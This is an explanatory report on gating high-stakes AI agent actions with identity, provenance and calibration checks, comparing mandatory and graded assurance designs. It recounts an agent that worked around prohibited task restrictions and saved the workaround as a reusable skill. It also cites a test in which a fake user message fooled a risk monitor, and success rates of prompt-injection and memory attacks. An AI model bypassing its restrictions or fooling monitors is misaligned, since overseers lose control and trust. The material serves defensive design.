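# Checking a model's identity and calibration before it takes a high-stakes action

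## What is checked before a high-stakes AI action

A high-stakes action is one whose failure could do serious or irreversible harm, such as a large payment or a medication order. Several designs published in 2026 would let an AI system take such an action only after an action gate, a component outside the model, has approved the request. Ordinary gates check the agent's permissions, such as whether it may use a particular account and up to what amount. The newer designs add two checks on the model itself. An identity check tests whether the running model and its configuration are the ones the organisation approved. A calibration check tests whether current evidence shows that the model's stated confidence is accurate enough for the kind of action it requests. In the strictest designs both checks are mandatory, so failing either one blocks the action regardless of the other results.

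### How an agent acts, and where a gate can stop it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts through tool calls. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a tool call as the name of a tool, such as "send e-mail", and its arguments. For a payment, the arguments would be the recipient's account, the amount and the currency.

*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request. The customer's own code then reads the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model continues from there. A gate can therefore check the request before the operation runs. For web search, code execution and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the code, normally before the response reaches the customer, so a gate in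 the customer's application would receive the call too late. A company that wants to gate its payments has to route them through a tool that its own code executes.

Engineers usually divide a gate into one component that decides and another that enforces, a division much older than AI agents. The policy decision point evaluates a request against the organisation's rules. The policy enforcement point holds the call, requests a decision and acts on it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final specification of the OpenID AuthZEN working group, defines a common message format for the two components. The enforcement point sends a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource and, optionally, some context. The decision point returns true or false, and false means the request "MUST NOT be permitted to go forward". Agent systems often add a third answer. The decision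 point that Shaw studied can allow a call, deny it or require human approval, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves a similar "review" decision for actions that are lawful but consequential. A gate fails closed if it blocks the action whenever a check fails or does not finish.

An authorization decision does little good if the agent can reach the tool without going through the check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies at least six places to enforce the decision. A guard right next to the model adds little overhead and can read the tool's name and arguments, but it may not have access to the state of the account, and it can't check calls that take a different path. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore puts enforcement in a single gateway in front of the systems that do the work. The model can produce any text, but no action reaches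 those systems unless the gateway admits it.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists blocking hooks in production in Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, which are products for building or running agents. These hooks make the framework wait for a policy decision before it runs a tool. Because the hooks are in the framework, an attacker who plants text that gets the model to request a tool must still get past the check. Whoever writes the policy chooses what to check. The *Authorization API* requires only a type and an identifier for the subject, and both can stay the same when the model inside an agent changes.

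### Which model is running, and where it came from

To specify exactly which model is in use, a developer names a model snapshot, which is one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces) with its own identifier. Many developers instead write an alias into their code, a name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot.

Providers routinely move an existing model name to a new snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that gpt-realtime-mini moved on 13 January 2026 to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025, and customers who wanted the previous one had to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. OpenAI also announced new snapshots for chat-latest four times between early May and early August 2026, while recommending a specific model for production use. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* similarly advised customers to name a version in production systems, because aliases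 typically moved to the newest snapshot within a week of its release.

An identity check needs the provider's rules for each model name, because names with the same form can work differently. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the belief that these newer dateless names are moving pointers a common misconception. A check that only looked for a date at the end of the name would mistake claude-sonnet-4-6 for an alias.

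Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour either. Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences under an unchanged model identifier. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handles images and told customers that some uses might improve, but the model's name stayed the same. Customers can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions or adding a tool. Designers therefore want a configuration fingerprint, which is a short code (a hash) computed from the model, its instructions, its tools and its settings that changes when any of them changes.

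*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader record called a scope fingerprint. It lists the model and provider identifiers, decoding and routing configuration, tool versions and data snapshots, and marks the provider's identity as unverified if nobody has verified it. "Agent calibration" here means requalifying an agent for a changed deployment, not calibrating its confidence. A fingerprint of either kind covers only what its maker can observe, so a customer who never learns of a change to the provider's router cannot include it.

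Provenance, which is separate from identity, is a model's documented origin and the chain of custody up to the copy now running. Suppose a hospital downloads a model from a mirror site, tests it, and later confirms that the running file has the same hash as the tested one. The identity check passes even if someone altered the file before the hospital downloaded it. In that case the hospital has approved a tampered model, and only a provenance check would reveal it.

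Some authors use "provenance" more widely. *KTP-Provenance* (Perkins, 2025), an experimental draft specification, includes the training data and the training process. It would require model makers to declare whether the people behind the web pages and books in the training data had consented, acknowledge a "knowledge debt" to them, and account for Indigenous knowledge. These may be good things to ask of a model maker, but a model with complete consent records can still be the wrong one to send a payment, so a gate needs provenance in the narrower sense of origin and custody.

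### Whether the model's confidence means anything

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Of 100 answers that a model gives at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right:

100 × 0.90 = 90

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so it does not reveal which of the 100 are wrong.

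Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but few people would let it pay invoices, because it is wrong 30% of the time. Two models can also both be right 90% of the time while only one of them reports low confidence on its mistakes. This matters for a rule that sends every payment below 95% confidence to a human, because the rule catches errors only if they tend to come with lower confidence.

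A model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to the words it produces, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or behaviour such as hedging and refusing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model may be well calibrated in one of these forms and poorly in another, so a calibration check has to specify which form it uses.

There is good reason to check a model's calibration rather than assume it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of prompting agents for their confidence, and with all three the stated confidence consistently exceeded the observed success rate. The stated confidence still helped to rank likely successes above likely failures, but it could not be read as a probability without a correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases.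 *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also found none for a longer list of releases since GPT-4, whose own report did include calibration curves. For now, an organisation that wants a calibration check has to collect the evidence itself.

Evidence about a model also has to come from the right risk class, a group of actions with similar possible harm that are held to the same requirements. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the decision component weighs an action's value and reversibility, among other things. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, counts a workflow as high-risk if a hidden fault in it can do real damage to people's health, safety or legal rights, disrupt critical operations, or cut people off from services they depend on. A company might put recallable payments under 1,000 euros in one class and irrevocable payments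 above 1 million euros in another. A good record on the small payments would be weak evidence about the large ones, which may involve different suppliers, contracts and types of fraud.

### A payment of 2 million euros

In a hypothetical case, a company's agent prepares supplier payments and calls its model by an alias. On Monday the alias points to snapshot A. The agent prepares a transfer of 2 million euros, and a manager approves it. On Tuesday night the provider switches the alias to snapshot B. On Wednesday, when the payment falls due, the agent issues the tool call.

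| Check | What it compares | Result on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent, account and amount with the company's payment rules | Passes, since none of them has changed |
| Identity | The running snapshot and configuration with the approved ones | Fails: the company approved A, and B is running |
| Provenance | B's origin and custody with the provider's documentation | Passes, if B is the provider's genuine release |
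| Calibration | B's stated confidence with B's record in this risk class | Fails: the company has a record only for A |

The calibration check is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose A made 200 payment decisions at 95% confidence last year and got 190 right, which matches its stated confidence. On Wednesday B also reports 95%. If the company filed its evidence under the alias, the gate retrieves A's record and passes B based on another model's results. Calibration evidence applies only to one snapshot in one configuration, so the gate must confirm the model's identity before using it. Confirming identity is not enough either, because the company could put B on its approved list without knowing how often B is right when it reports 95% confidence.

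B could well be the better model and still fail this check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and please human raters, can damage calibration even as accuracy rises. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods of estimating confidence carry over from earlier saved stages of a model's training to later ones. They focused on questions that one stage answered correctly and another wrongly. On these, methods without access to the later stages did worse than methods trained on them, even when they looked well calibrated on the full set of questions. The study used small and medium-sized open models answering trivia and biomedical questions, so the size of the effect for payments is unknown, but its direction is enough to make using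 A's record for B a bad idea.

Zabolotnii proposes tying an approval to named versions, so that it lapses if any of them changes before the action. The manager's Monday approval would therefore be void. One could object that the manager approved a payment, not a model. If the gate holds the agent to the exact account and amount the manager saw, B can get little wrong. The objection is weaker if B still has to decide something on Wednesday, such as which of two bank accounts on file is current or whether a late credit note changes the sum.

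### Knight Capital, 2012

Running the wrong version of a powerful system was dangerous before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

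Knight ran an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. It behaved much like an alias, because the same name led to different code depending on which server received the order.

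Power Peg originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Any confidence people had in the old code was based on a configuration that no longer existed. When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares.

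Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight's staff did not know which version of the code was at fault, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those as well. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

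An identity check would have been easy for Knight, which owned the servers and could have compared the files on them. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface cannot inspect the weights in the same way. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and for having no firm-wide capital limit that stopped trading automatically. Either control might have reduced the loss even if no one knew which code was running.

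## The case for mandatory checks on the model

Advocates of mandatory checks hold that a model has no authority to take a high-stakes action until all the required evidence is in place. Someone must have identified the model and shown that it is fit for that class of action, and good results on other checks don't make up for the lack of either. For example, the checks would block a payment by an unidentified model even if it had the right permissions, sent a well-formed request and reported 99% confidence.

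Two proposals from 2026 develop this position in detail, though neither quite covers all of it. Zabolotnii published the Runtime Assurance Contract in September. It can include a calibration check but does not require one. Erik Passoja's Accountability-Gated Deployment has no calibration check. He sent it in January to NIST, the US standards institute, and later attached it to *Response to Consultation* (2026), a comment to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard setter for finance.

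### Why other good results do not count

Zabolotnii builds on an old distinction in research on how people choose. Under an additive rule, a good result on one attribute can compensate for a bad result on another, as when a tenant accepts a long commute for low rent. Under a conjunctive rule, every attribute has to pass on its own. Compensation is a matter of taste for a tenant, but for safety conditions Zabolotnii calls it "the mechanism by which a satisfied condition licenses a violated one".

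Additive rules do turn up in practice. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of being a request for credentials scores too little on that signal alone:

0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38

If a company added its identity check to the same sum at the same weight, a mismatch detected with certainty would score 0.45, and the payment would go through. A lower threshold would fix this. Zabolotnii proves that with simple yes-or-no signals, a carefully tuned sum refuses exactly the same cases as a conjunction. So part of the case for a conjunction is that nobody has to get the weights right.

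A failed identity check also undermines the other evidence in a way that no weighting captures. The calibration record, the test results and the manager's approval all concern one particular model, so if a different one is running, they can't offset the failure.

This argument is weaker for calibration. A correctly identified model without a calibration record still has valid permissions and perhaps a good accuracy score, and a company could coherently give those some weight. The case for a mandatory calibration check has to rest on how the gate uses the model's confidence.

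### The Runtime Assurance Contract

The contract is a formal policy that determines what an agent may do next, given the evidence so far. Zabolotnii presents it as the minimum that an implementable policy needs, not as a working product. It has six parts.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Autonomy boundary (B) | Whether the policy allows a proposed action, denies it or requires a review |
| Component eligibility (K) | Whether a particular component, such as a model, may do a particular task now |
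| Transition policy (Π) | The next step, such as retry, switch to another component, escalate, act or stop |
| Human authority and capacity (H) | Who reviews, who can veto, the deadline and the load a reviewer can carry |
| Evidence schema (E) | What every step must leave in the record |
| Hard gates (G) | The mandatory tests that must all pass before the action |

Both checks on the model belong in the eligibility function. This function takes a component, a task, the context, the evidence so far and the version of the policy, and returns 1 (eligible) or 0 (not eligible). Zabolotnii writes that eligibility may depend on capability, calibration, modality (the kind of input), version and domain. For supplier payments, a company could define the function to return 1 only if the running snapshot is on the approved list and has a current calibration record for the payment's risk class.

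The best model available may be ineligible while a weaker one with a suitable record is eligible. The gate rechecks eligibility before each use of a component, and again after a retry, a switch or a change of policy. But the contract allows, and does not require, the eligibility function to consider calibration, so a company could ignore calibration and still comply.

Each hard gate has three possible outcomes: pass (1), fail (0) and unknown (⊥). Unknown covers a test that did not run or gave no answer. The formula for permission is a conjunction, where ∧ means "and":

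Permit = [next step is "act"] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

The action can proceed only if the transition policy selects "act" and every applicable gate returns 1. An unknown result therefore blocks the action just as a failure does, even if the other five gates pass. An engineer could try to bypass a gate by declaring it not applicable, so the contract allows an omission only if the policy itself records the gate's scope and the reason for omitting it.

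In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the context gate fails and the agent has to fetch the list again. Once the list is current, the supervision gate requires a clinician with the right credentials who can respond in time, so the agent has to escalate instead of acting. An ordinary permission system could have allowed every tool call.

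Zabolotnii derives five invariants (rules that hold whatever the agent does) from the contract. Authority separation means that no learned component can authorize a consequential action or change the limits of its own autonomy. If a company has a second model review the payments, that model's verdict counts as evidence for the gate but does not authorize them. A second invariant requires every gate to fail closed. Oversight viability means that if no qualified reviewer can respond by the deadline, the action waits or stops, and silence never counts as approval. Under evidence continuity, a missing record is an operational failure, not paperwork to complete later. The fifth invariant, confidence asymmetry, limits the effect of a model's stated confidence.

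A reported incident suggests why an agent should not be able to extend its own authority. An open-source harness, the program that runs a model as an agent, saved skills that the model had written and reused them later without review. Zabolotnii recounts the developers' report that the agent found a way around the restrictions on its task. Its instructions explicitly prohibited this, but it used the workaround anyway, saved it as a skill and kept improving it. Zabolotnii does not argue that the contract's gates would have prevented this.

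A check on the weights alone would have missed the change, which was in the saved skills. A configuration fingerprint that covered those skills would have detected it. But it would also change whenever the agent saved something harmless, so a company with a mandatory identity check would have to re-approve such an agent very often or stop it from rewriting itself.

### Low confidence counts and high confidence does not

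Confidence asymmetry is the rule that low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy, but high confidence does not exempt it from any independent check. If an agent reports 60% confidence in a supplier's account number, a gate can send the payment to a manager. If the agent reports 99%, the payment must still pass every gate that applies.

The rule makes sense because needless caution is much less harmful than misplaced confidence. If the model is unsure about a valid payment, a manager spends ten minutes reviewing it, but if the model is sure about a bad payment and the gate relies on it, the payment goes out. Suppose a company let payments above 99% confidence skip review, and 1,000 payments a year qualified. About 10 would be wrong if the model were right 99% of the time on those payments, but 50 would be wrong if it were right only 95% of the time, and no reviewer would have seen any of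 them.

An attacker may also be able to influence a score. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of a monitor that rates the risk of each tool call. The monitor holds any call rated 3 out of 10 or higher for human review. When the testers added a fake message from the user, the mean rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below the threshold. The test covered a monitor's ratings rather than an agent's confidence in itself, but an agent also bases its confidence on text that an attacker may have written.

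Calibration needs checking even if high confidence gives an agent no advantage, because the rule still depends on the model reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the gate sends payments below 90% confidence to a manager. If a model reports 95% when it should report 70%, the payment won't be sent for review.

A calibration check alone can't settle whether a model should take a high-stakes action, because a calibrated model may still report the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. Under the contract, whoever writes the policy chooses both the method and the threshold.

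The case for a mandatory calibration check is weaker when the model's confidence doesn't determine who reviews an action. If a company sends every payment above 1 million euros to a manager, whatever confidence the model reports, the check adds much less, unless the manager tends to trust a request marked "95% confident".

### Accountability-Gated Deployment

Passoja models the checks on those used by cash machines. As Passoja describes it, a Citibank customer can withdraw $200 from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday because separate authorities verify the customer's identity, the account, the relationship between the banks and compliance with regulation at the moment of the transaction. The banks use the record to settle on Monday. Every check must pass, so a large balance does not help a customer who enters the wrong PIN.

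Passoja's rule for agents is "no credential, no action." It would apply to agents whose tools can make lasting changes in the outside world above a set level of risk, which excludes ordinary chatbots. Passoja has filed patent applications on accountability for autonomous systems.

Before the agent starts work, an issuer signs a credential for it. The credential lists the classes of action the agent may take, the period for which the credential is valid, the responsible developer, deployer and operator, and a way to check whether the issuer has revoked it. It also contains a hash of the approved configuration, which covers the model's identifier or weights, the scaffold (the software around the model), the list of permitted tools and the deployment settings. If any of these changes, the credential no longer authorizes any action.

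There is good reason to check more than the weights. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, treats two deployments of the same weights as one model even if they behave differently. It places most identity-related vulnerabilities in the configuration and credentials, where an attacker can inject instructions, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the model.

When the agent requests an action, an enforcement point between the agent and its tools goes through seven steps:

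1. It extracts the identity and accountability credentials from the request.
2. It verifies the agent's identity through the signature, the registry and the list of revoked credentials.
3. It verifies the accountability credential, including the issuer, the dates, the permitted actions and the configuration hash.
4. It verifies that the credentials belong to this particular request.
5. If the action moves machinery, it verifies the safety interlocks.
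6. It issues a token or denies the request with a reason code.
7. The tool validates the token and carries out the action, and the enforcement point writes a receipt.

The token is short-lived and valid only for that request, so passing the check once does not authorize an agent to make later payments. Passoja specifies tests that a working system should pass, including denying a replayed request, a stolen token, and a request whose configuration changed after approval, but reports no results for them.

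The evidence the issuer demands depends on the tier. Tier 1 covers life safety, critical infrastructure and large-scale finance. It requires an outside assessment, a human in the loop for irreversible actions, real-time alerts and continuous checks that the credential is still valid. Tier 2 covers commercial transactions and professional services, and requires only documented controls, incident reports and standard logs. Tier 3 covers limited and reversible actions and requires only basic verification and logs. Passoja doesn't specify the amount at which a payment becomes "large-scale", so a bank would have to set the threshold itself.

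The gate never tests whether the model's confidence is accurate. Calibration is not part of the credential or the seven steps. It is also not among the qualities Passoja suggests an assessor might rate, which include how often a human checks the agent and how reliably someone can shut it down. An issuer could refuse credentials to any model without a calibration record, but the enforcement point would still confirm only that the credential was valid, and the calibration evidence could be as old as the credential.

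### The 2-million-euro payment under both designs

In the earlier example, a manager approved a transfer of 2 million euros on Monday, when the company's alias pointed to snapshot A. By Wednesday, when the payment fell due, the alias pointed to snapshot B. Suppose the company has adopted the Runtime Assurance Contract, requires a review for this amount, and has made eligibility depend on both the snapshot and its calibration record. Zabolotnii lists six minimal gates, which would give these results on Wednesday:

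| Gate | Passes if | Result on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The policy allows the action, or a reviewer has approved it | Fails, because the approval lapsed when the model changed |
| Context | The required information is fresh and traceable | Passes, if the invoice and bank details are current |
| Evidence | The record is complete and comes from valid sources | Passes |
| Eligibility | The component may do this task in this version and domain | Fails, because B is not approved and has no calibration record |
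| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond in time | Passes, if the manager is at work |
| Resolution | No failure on the way to the action remains unresolved | Fails until the company has dealt with the others |

The company could call snapshot A using its own identifier, if the provider still offers it, and ask the manager to approve again. If the gate cannot determine which snapshot is behind the alias, eligibility is unknown rather than failed, but the gate still stops the payment. A gate that files its records under the alias would pass snapshot B.

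Under Passoja's design, the company's credential contains a hash that the issuer computed with snapshot A. On Wednesday the running configuration gives a different hash, so the enforcement point denies the payment at step 3. But the design accepts a model identifier in place of the weights. If the company used the alias as the identifier, the hash is the same on Wednesday as on Monday. In Passoja's diagram, the hash also arrives with the agent's request, so the enforcement point has to trust whatever computed it.

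Suppose that by Thursday, a day later, the company has reviewed B, added it to the approved list and obtained a new credential. Passoja's gate would now let B send the payment, subject to any human confirmation the tier requires. The contract, with calibration in its eligibility function, would still block the payment because B has no record of payment decisions. That is safer, but B needs payment decisions to build a record. The company could have B propose payments for a while and let a person or an approved model make the decisions.

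### Whether separate checks catch separate failures

Requiring several checks to pass is worth the trouble only if each one catches something the others miss. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured this for two checks that resemble an identity check. Their gate lets a request through only if the requester's credential is valid, four policy rules hold, a risk score is within its limit, and the software that will carry out the action passes attestation, which relies on a signed statement about what is running.

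In the main test, with 1,093 synthetic attacks, the credential and attestation checks blocked only eight attacks that the policy and risk rules had missed. The researchers had always paired bad credentials with tampered software, so either check alone caught all eight. When they assigned the two faults independently and repeated the test on ten sets of requests, 92 attacks got past the policy and risk rules. The credential check blocked 61 of them, the attestation check blocked 58, and the two together blocked all 92.

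It follows that 27 attacks failed both checks and 65 failed only one:

61 + 58 − 92 = 27

A gate that required a pass on only one of the two checks would have let those 65 through. Neither check refused any additional legitimate requests, but none of the legitimate requests in the test had faulty credentials or altered software that could have caused a refusal.

Ali and colleagues only simulated the attestation, and it covered the code of the program that carries out the action, not the model. They also did not measure calibration. Their result is therefore good evidence for requiring each check to pass on its own, but not for requiring identity and calibration checks in particular.

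### What companies and regulators use now

At least one commercial governance product, ASCEND, checks a model's status at every action against a registry of the models a customer uses. According to OW-KAI Technologies' *AI Model Registry* (2026), the customer's code submits a model identifier with each action, or ASCEND takes the identifier from the agent's registration. The request can proceed if the registry lists the model as approved or partially approved, but ASCEND returns an error if the model is unregistered or not approved.

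This is narrower than the identity check in either proposal. The documented procedure looks up the name the caller supplies but does not compare it with the model the provider is serving. One example identifier in the documentation is "gpt-4-production". A payment agent that submitted a name like that on Wednesday would pass whether the provider was serving snapshot A or snapshot B.

ASCEND bases approval on four sets of rules: the EU's data protection law, US law on company accounts, US rules on health data and the card industry's security standard. Approval under one of them is enough for "partially approved" status, which lets a request proceed. Approval does not depend on calibration.

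Guidance from standards bodies mostly concerns the agent rather than the model inside it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from its cybersecurity centre, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and that tokens be short-lived and narrow in scope. A bank can use such a credential to identify the agent making a request, but the credential can stay valid when the provider replaces the model. The post also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. This gives some support to automatic checks, which don't depend on a person's attention, although NIST does not propose any on the model.

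In a comment to the FSB, Passoja argued that the draft governed institutions and their oversight of AI, but not the agent's action at the moment it happens. The comment was one of many the consultation received. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) dates the consultation to 10 June, with comments due by 22 July, and lists responses from banking associations, insurers and individuals.

The final guidance of 15 October goes some way towards that. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans. The guidance therefore relies on a person, not an automated check of the model, at the moment of action. DIGIT's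 *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the twelve practices, all voluntary, which include regular performance tests and closer management of outside AI providers.

### A gate is only as good as its detectors

Critics who accept the conjunction can still object that each gate relies on a detector, the software that looks for the fault. If no detector looks for a fault, every gate returns 1 and the action goes ahead, as Zabolotnii concedes. On test cases that another vendor's model wrote without seeing the gate, the conjunction admitted 35 of 79 faulty actions. Zabolotnii attributes 19 of the 35 to the test set-up or to faults the detectors were never meant to catch.

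Checks on the model miss many attacks because those attacks don't change the model. In the main test by Ali and colleagues, 96 of 206 prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the agent reads) succeeded, as did 84 of 145 attacks on the agent's memory. Adding the credential and attestation checks changed neither number. The requests that succeeded were all for permitted tools and data, so only the risk score could have stopped them. The requests were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

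However, the checks would have the same blind spot with a real payment. A forged invoice doesn't change an approved model's snapshot or fingerprint. The model's calibration record may not help either, if the company built it from genuine invoices.

Zabolotnii replies that a conjunction at least records which gate returned false. No one can tell from a total risk score of 0.7 whether the model was wrong, the data was stale or the reviewer was missing, and each of these needs a different repair. The record does not, however, explain why the model behaved as it did.

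This helps an engineer who has to fix a blocked payment, or a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer. It does little about the 35 faulty actions that got through, since they passed every gate. After a loss, investigators could see the results of each check and work out which detector was missing, but the money would be gone. To stop an approved and well-calibrated model from paying a forged invoice, a company needs a gate that checks the invoice, and both designs allow one to be added.

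## The case for graded assurance instead of pass or fail

Supporters of graded assurance point out that risk is a matter of degree. A company that demands the same evidence for a refund of 40 euros as for a transfer of 2 million euros will check the refund too heavily or the transfer too lightly. Under graded assurance, the company demands more evidence for riskier actions and less from agents with a good track record. A new agent starts with little autonomy and gains more as it builds that record.

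A company can grade its requirements and still insist that each action meet all of them, or it can add the evidence up so that a strong result on one check makes up for a failure on another. NIST called these approaches "criteria-based" and "score-based" in its 2020 guidance on zero trust, a way of securing networks that gives no user or device automatic trust. NIST considered scores more flexible when they also use the requester's recent history, because they adapt faster than rules that administrators edit by hand.

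Grading the requirements is easy to defend, but it is much harder to justify letting good results on some checks offset bad results on others when one of them checks the model's identity.

### Ordered levels of assurance

The most explicit statement of the position comes from Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Zagarella submitted it as an individual, so it has no standing as a standard, and reports no tests of the design. Before an action proceeds, the gate goes through four steps:

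1. It obtains a risk signal for the request.
2. It derives an assurance requirement from the signal, which is one of several ordered levels.
3. It determines whether the request meets the requirement.
4. It lets the action proceed only if the request does, and records the decision.

The levels depend on the type of action. When an agent carries out a task, they range from acting alone, to drafting something for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorization. When an agent verifies the person it acts for, they range from a light check with one factor to a full check by several methods. When it chooses a computing resource, such as a model, they range from picking one to having several cross-check each other.

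Although the levels are graded, the decision at each level is pass or fail. A request that needs a manager's confirmation can't proceed on an excellent track record alone. Passoja's credentials work similarly, with higher tiers requiring more evidence. Advocates of mandatory checks could accept this if the levels for high-stakes actions always included both checks on the model. But Zagarella lets the company decide what each level requires, so the company could omit either check.

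The risk signal is the weak point of graded assurance. An attacker who can make a large transfer look routine lowers the requirement, and the gate approves the transfer without breaking any rule. Zagarella recommends watching for requirements that drift below those for similar past actions. Mandatory checks have a milder version of this problem, because someone still has to decide which actions count as high-stakes.

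### A language model as the judge of risk

Zagarella does not specify how to compute the risk. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, by Fleming, Kundu and Kompella of Cisco (2025), proposes using a language model as a judge for tasks that no existing policy covers. The model reads the agent's goal and a list of tools with a risk score for each. It then drafts a policy for the task, computes an overall risk and estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1.

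The gate sends a request to a security officer if the risk or the uncertainty is above its threshold. In one worked case, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, which requires a firewall change with a risk of 9.5 out of 10 and a restore from backup with a risk of 7.0. The judge uses the higher risk, 9.5, and reports an uncertainty of 0.75. Both are above their thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6, so the request goes to the officer. In the other case, an agent counts new sales leads and posts the total to a chat channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the gate approves the request automatically.

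In both cases, the risk and the uncertainty support the same decision. The rule matters more when they conflict, and here too, high confidence doesn't offset high risk. If the judge were almost certain about the firewall change, with an uncertainty of 0.10, the request would still go to a person because its risk of 9.5 exceeds 8.0.

Offsetting can return through the risk score, however. Fleming and colleagues prefer the maximum as a simple and conservative choice, but they also allow a weighted sum. Suppose a company averaged the firewall change with a harmless tool rated 2.0:

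(9.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 5.75

The gate would now approve the firewall change, because the agent also planned to use something safe.

The judge's uncertainty estimate also needs a calibration check. If the estimate is 0.10 when it should be 0.75, a badly designed policy for a medium-risk task is approved. Fleming and colleagues leave calibration to future work and illustrate the design without running an experiment.

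### One failure and six passes

If autonomy should be earned, there must be a rule for moving between levels. Zagarella proposes a "fast-down, slow-up" control law, which reduces autonomy quickly by raising the assurance requirement and restores it slowly by lowering that requirement. When a piece of the agent's work fails verification, the requirement for that class of action immediately rises by one level. It may fall by one level only after the share of passed tests has stayed above a threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles. The asymmetry makes sense because a missed safety problem usually does much more harm than a period of unnecessary checks.

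Suppose a company uses three levels for payments. At level 1 the agent pays alone, at level 2 a manager confirms its draft, and at level 3 the agent must wait for a manager's authorization. The company treats each test as one cycle and calculates the pass rate over the last four tests. It relaxes the requirement only after the pass rate exceeds 90% for three cycles in a row. The agent starts at level 1 with a clean record.

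| Test | Result | Passes in the last four | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Fail | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Pass | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Pass | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Pass | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Pass | 4 | 2, after one cycle above 90% |
| 7 | Pass | 4 | 2, after two cycles |
| 8 | Pass | 4 | 1, after three cycles |

Undoing one failure takes six passes. If the agent had also failed test 3, it would have moved to level 3 and needed nine passes in a row to return to level 1, assuming the count of cycles restarts at each level.

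The draft gives two conflicting rules for raising the requirement, and a company would have to resolve the conflict. In one passage, a single failure raises the requirement. In the next, the requirement rises when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold and stays the same while the rate is between the two thresholds. If the company set the lower threshold at 50%, the failure in test 2 would leave the pass rate at 75% and the agent would keep paying alone. With a window of 100 tests and a lower threshold of 95%, an agent with a clean record could fail five times before anything changed. For high-stakes actions, only the single-failure rule is fast enough to be called "fast-down".

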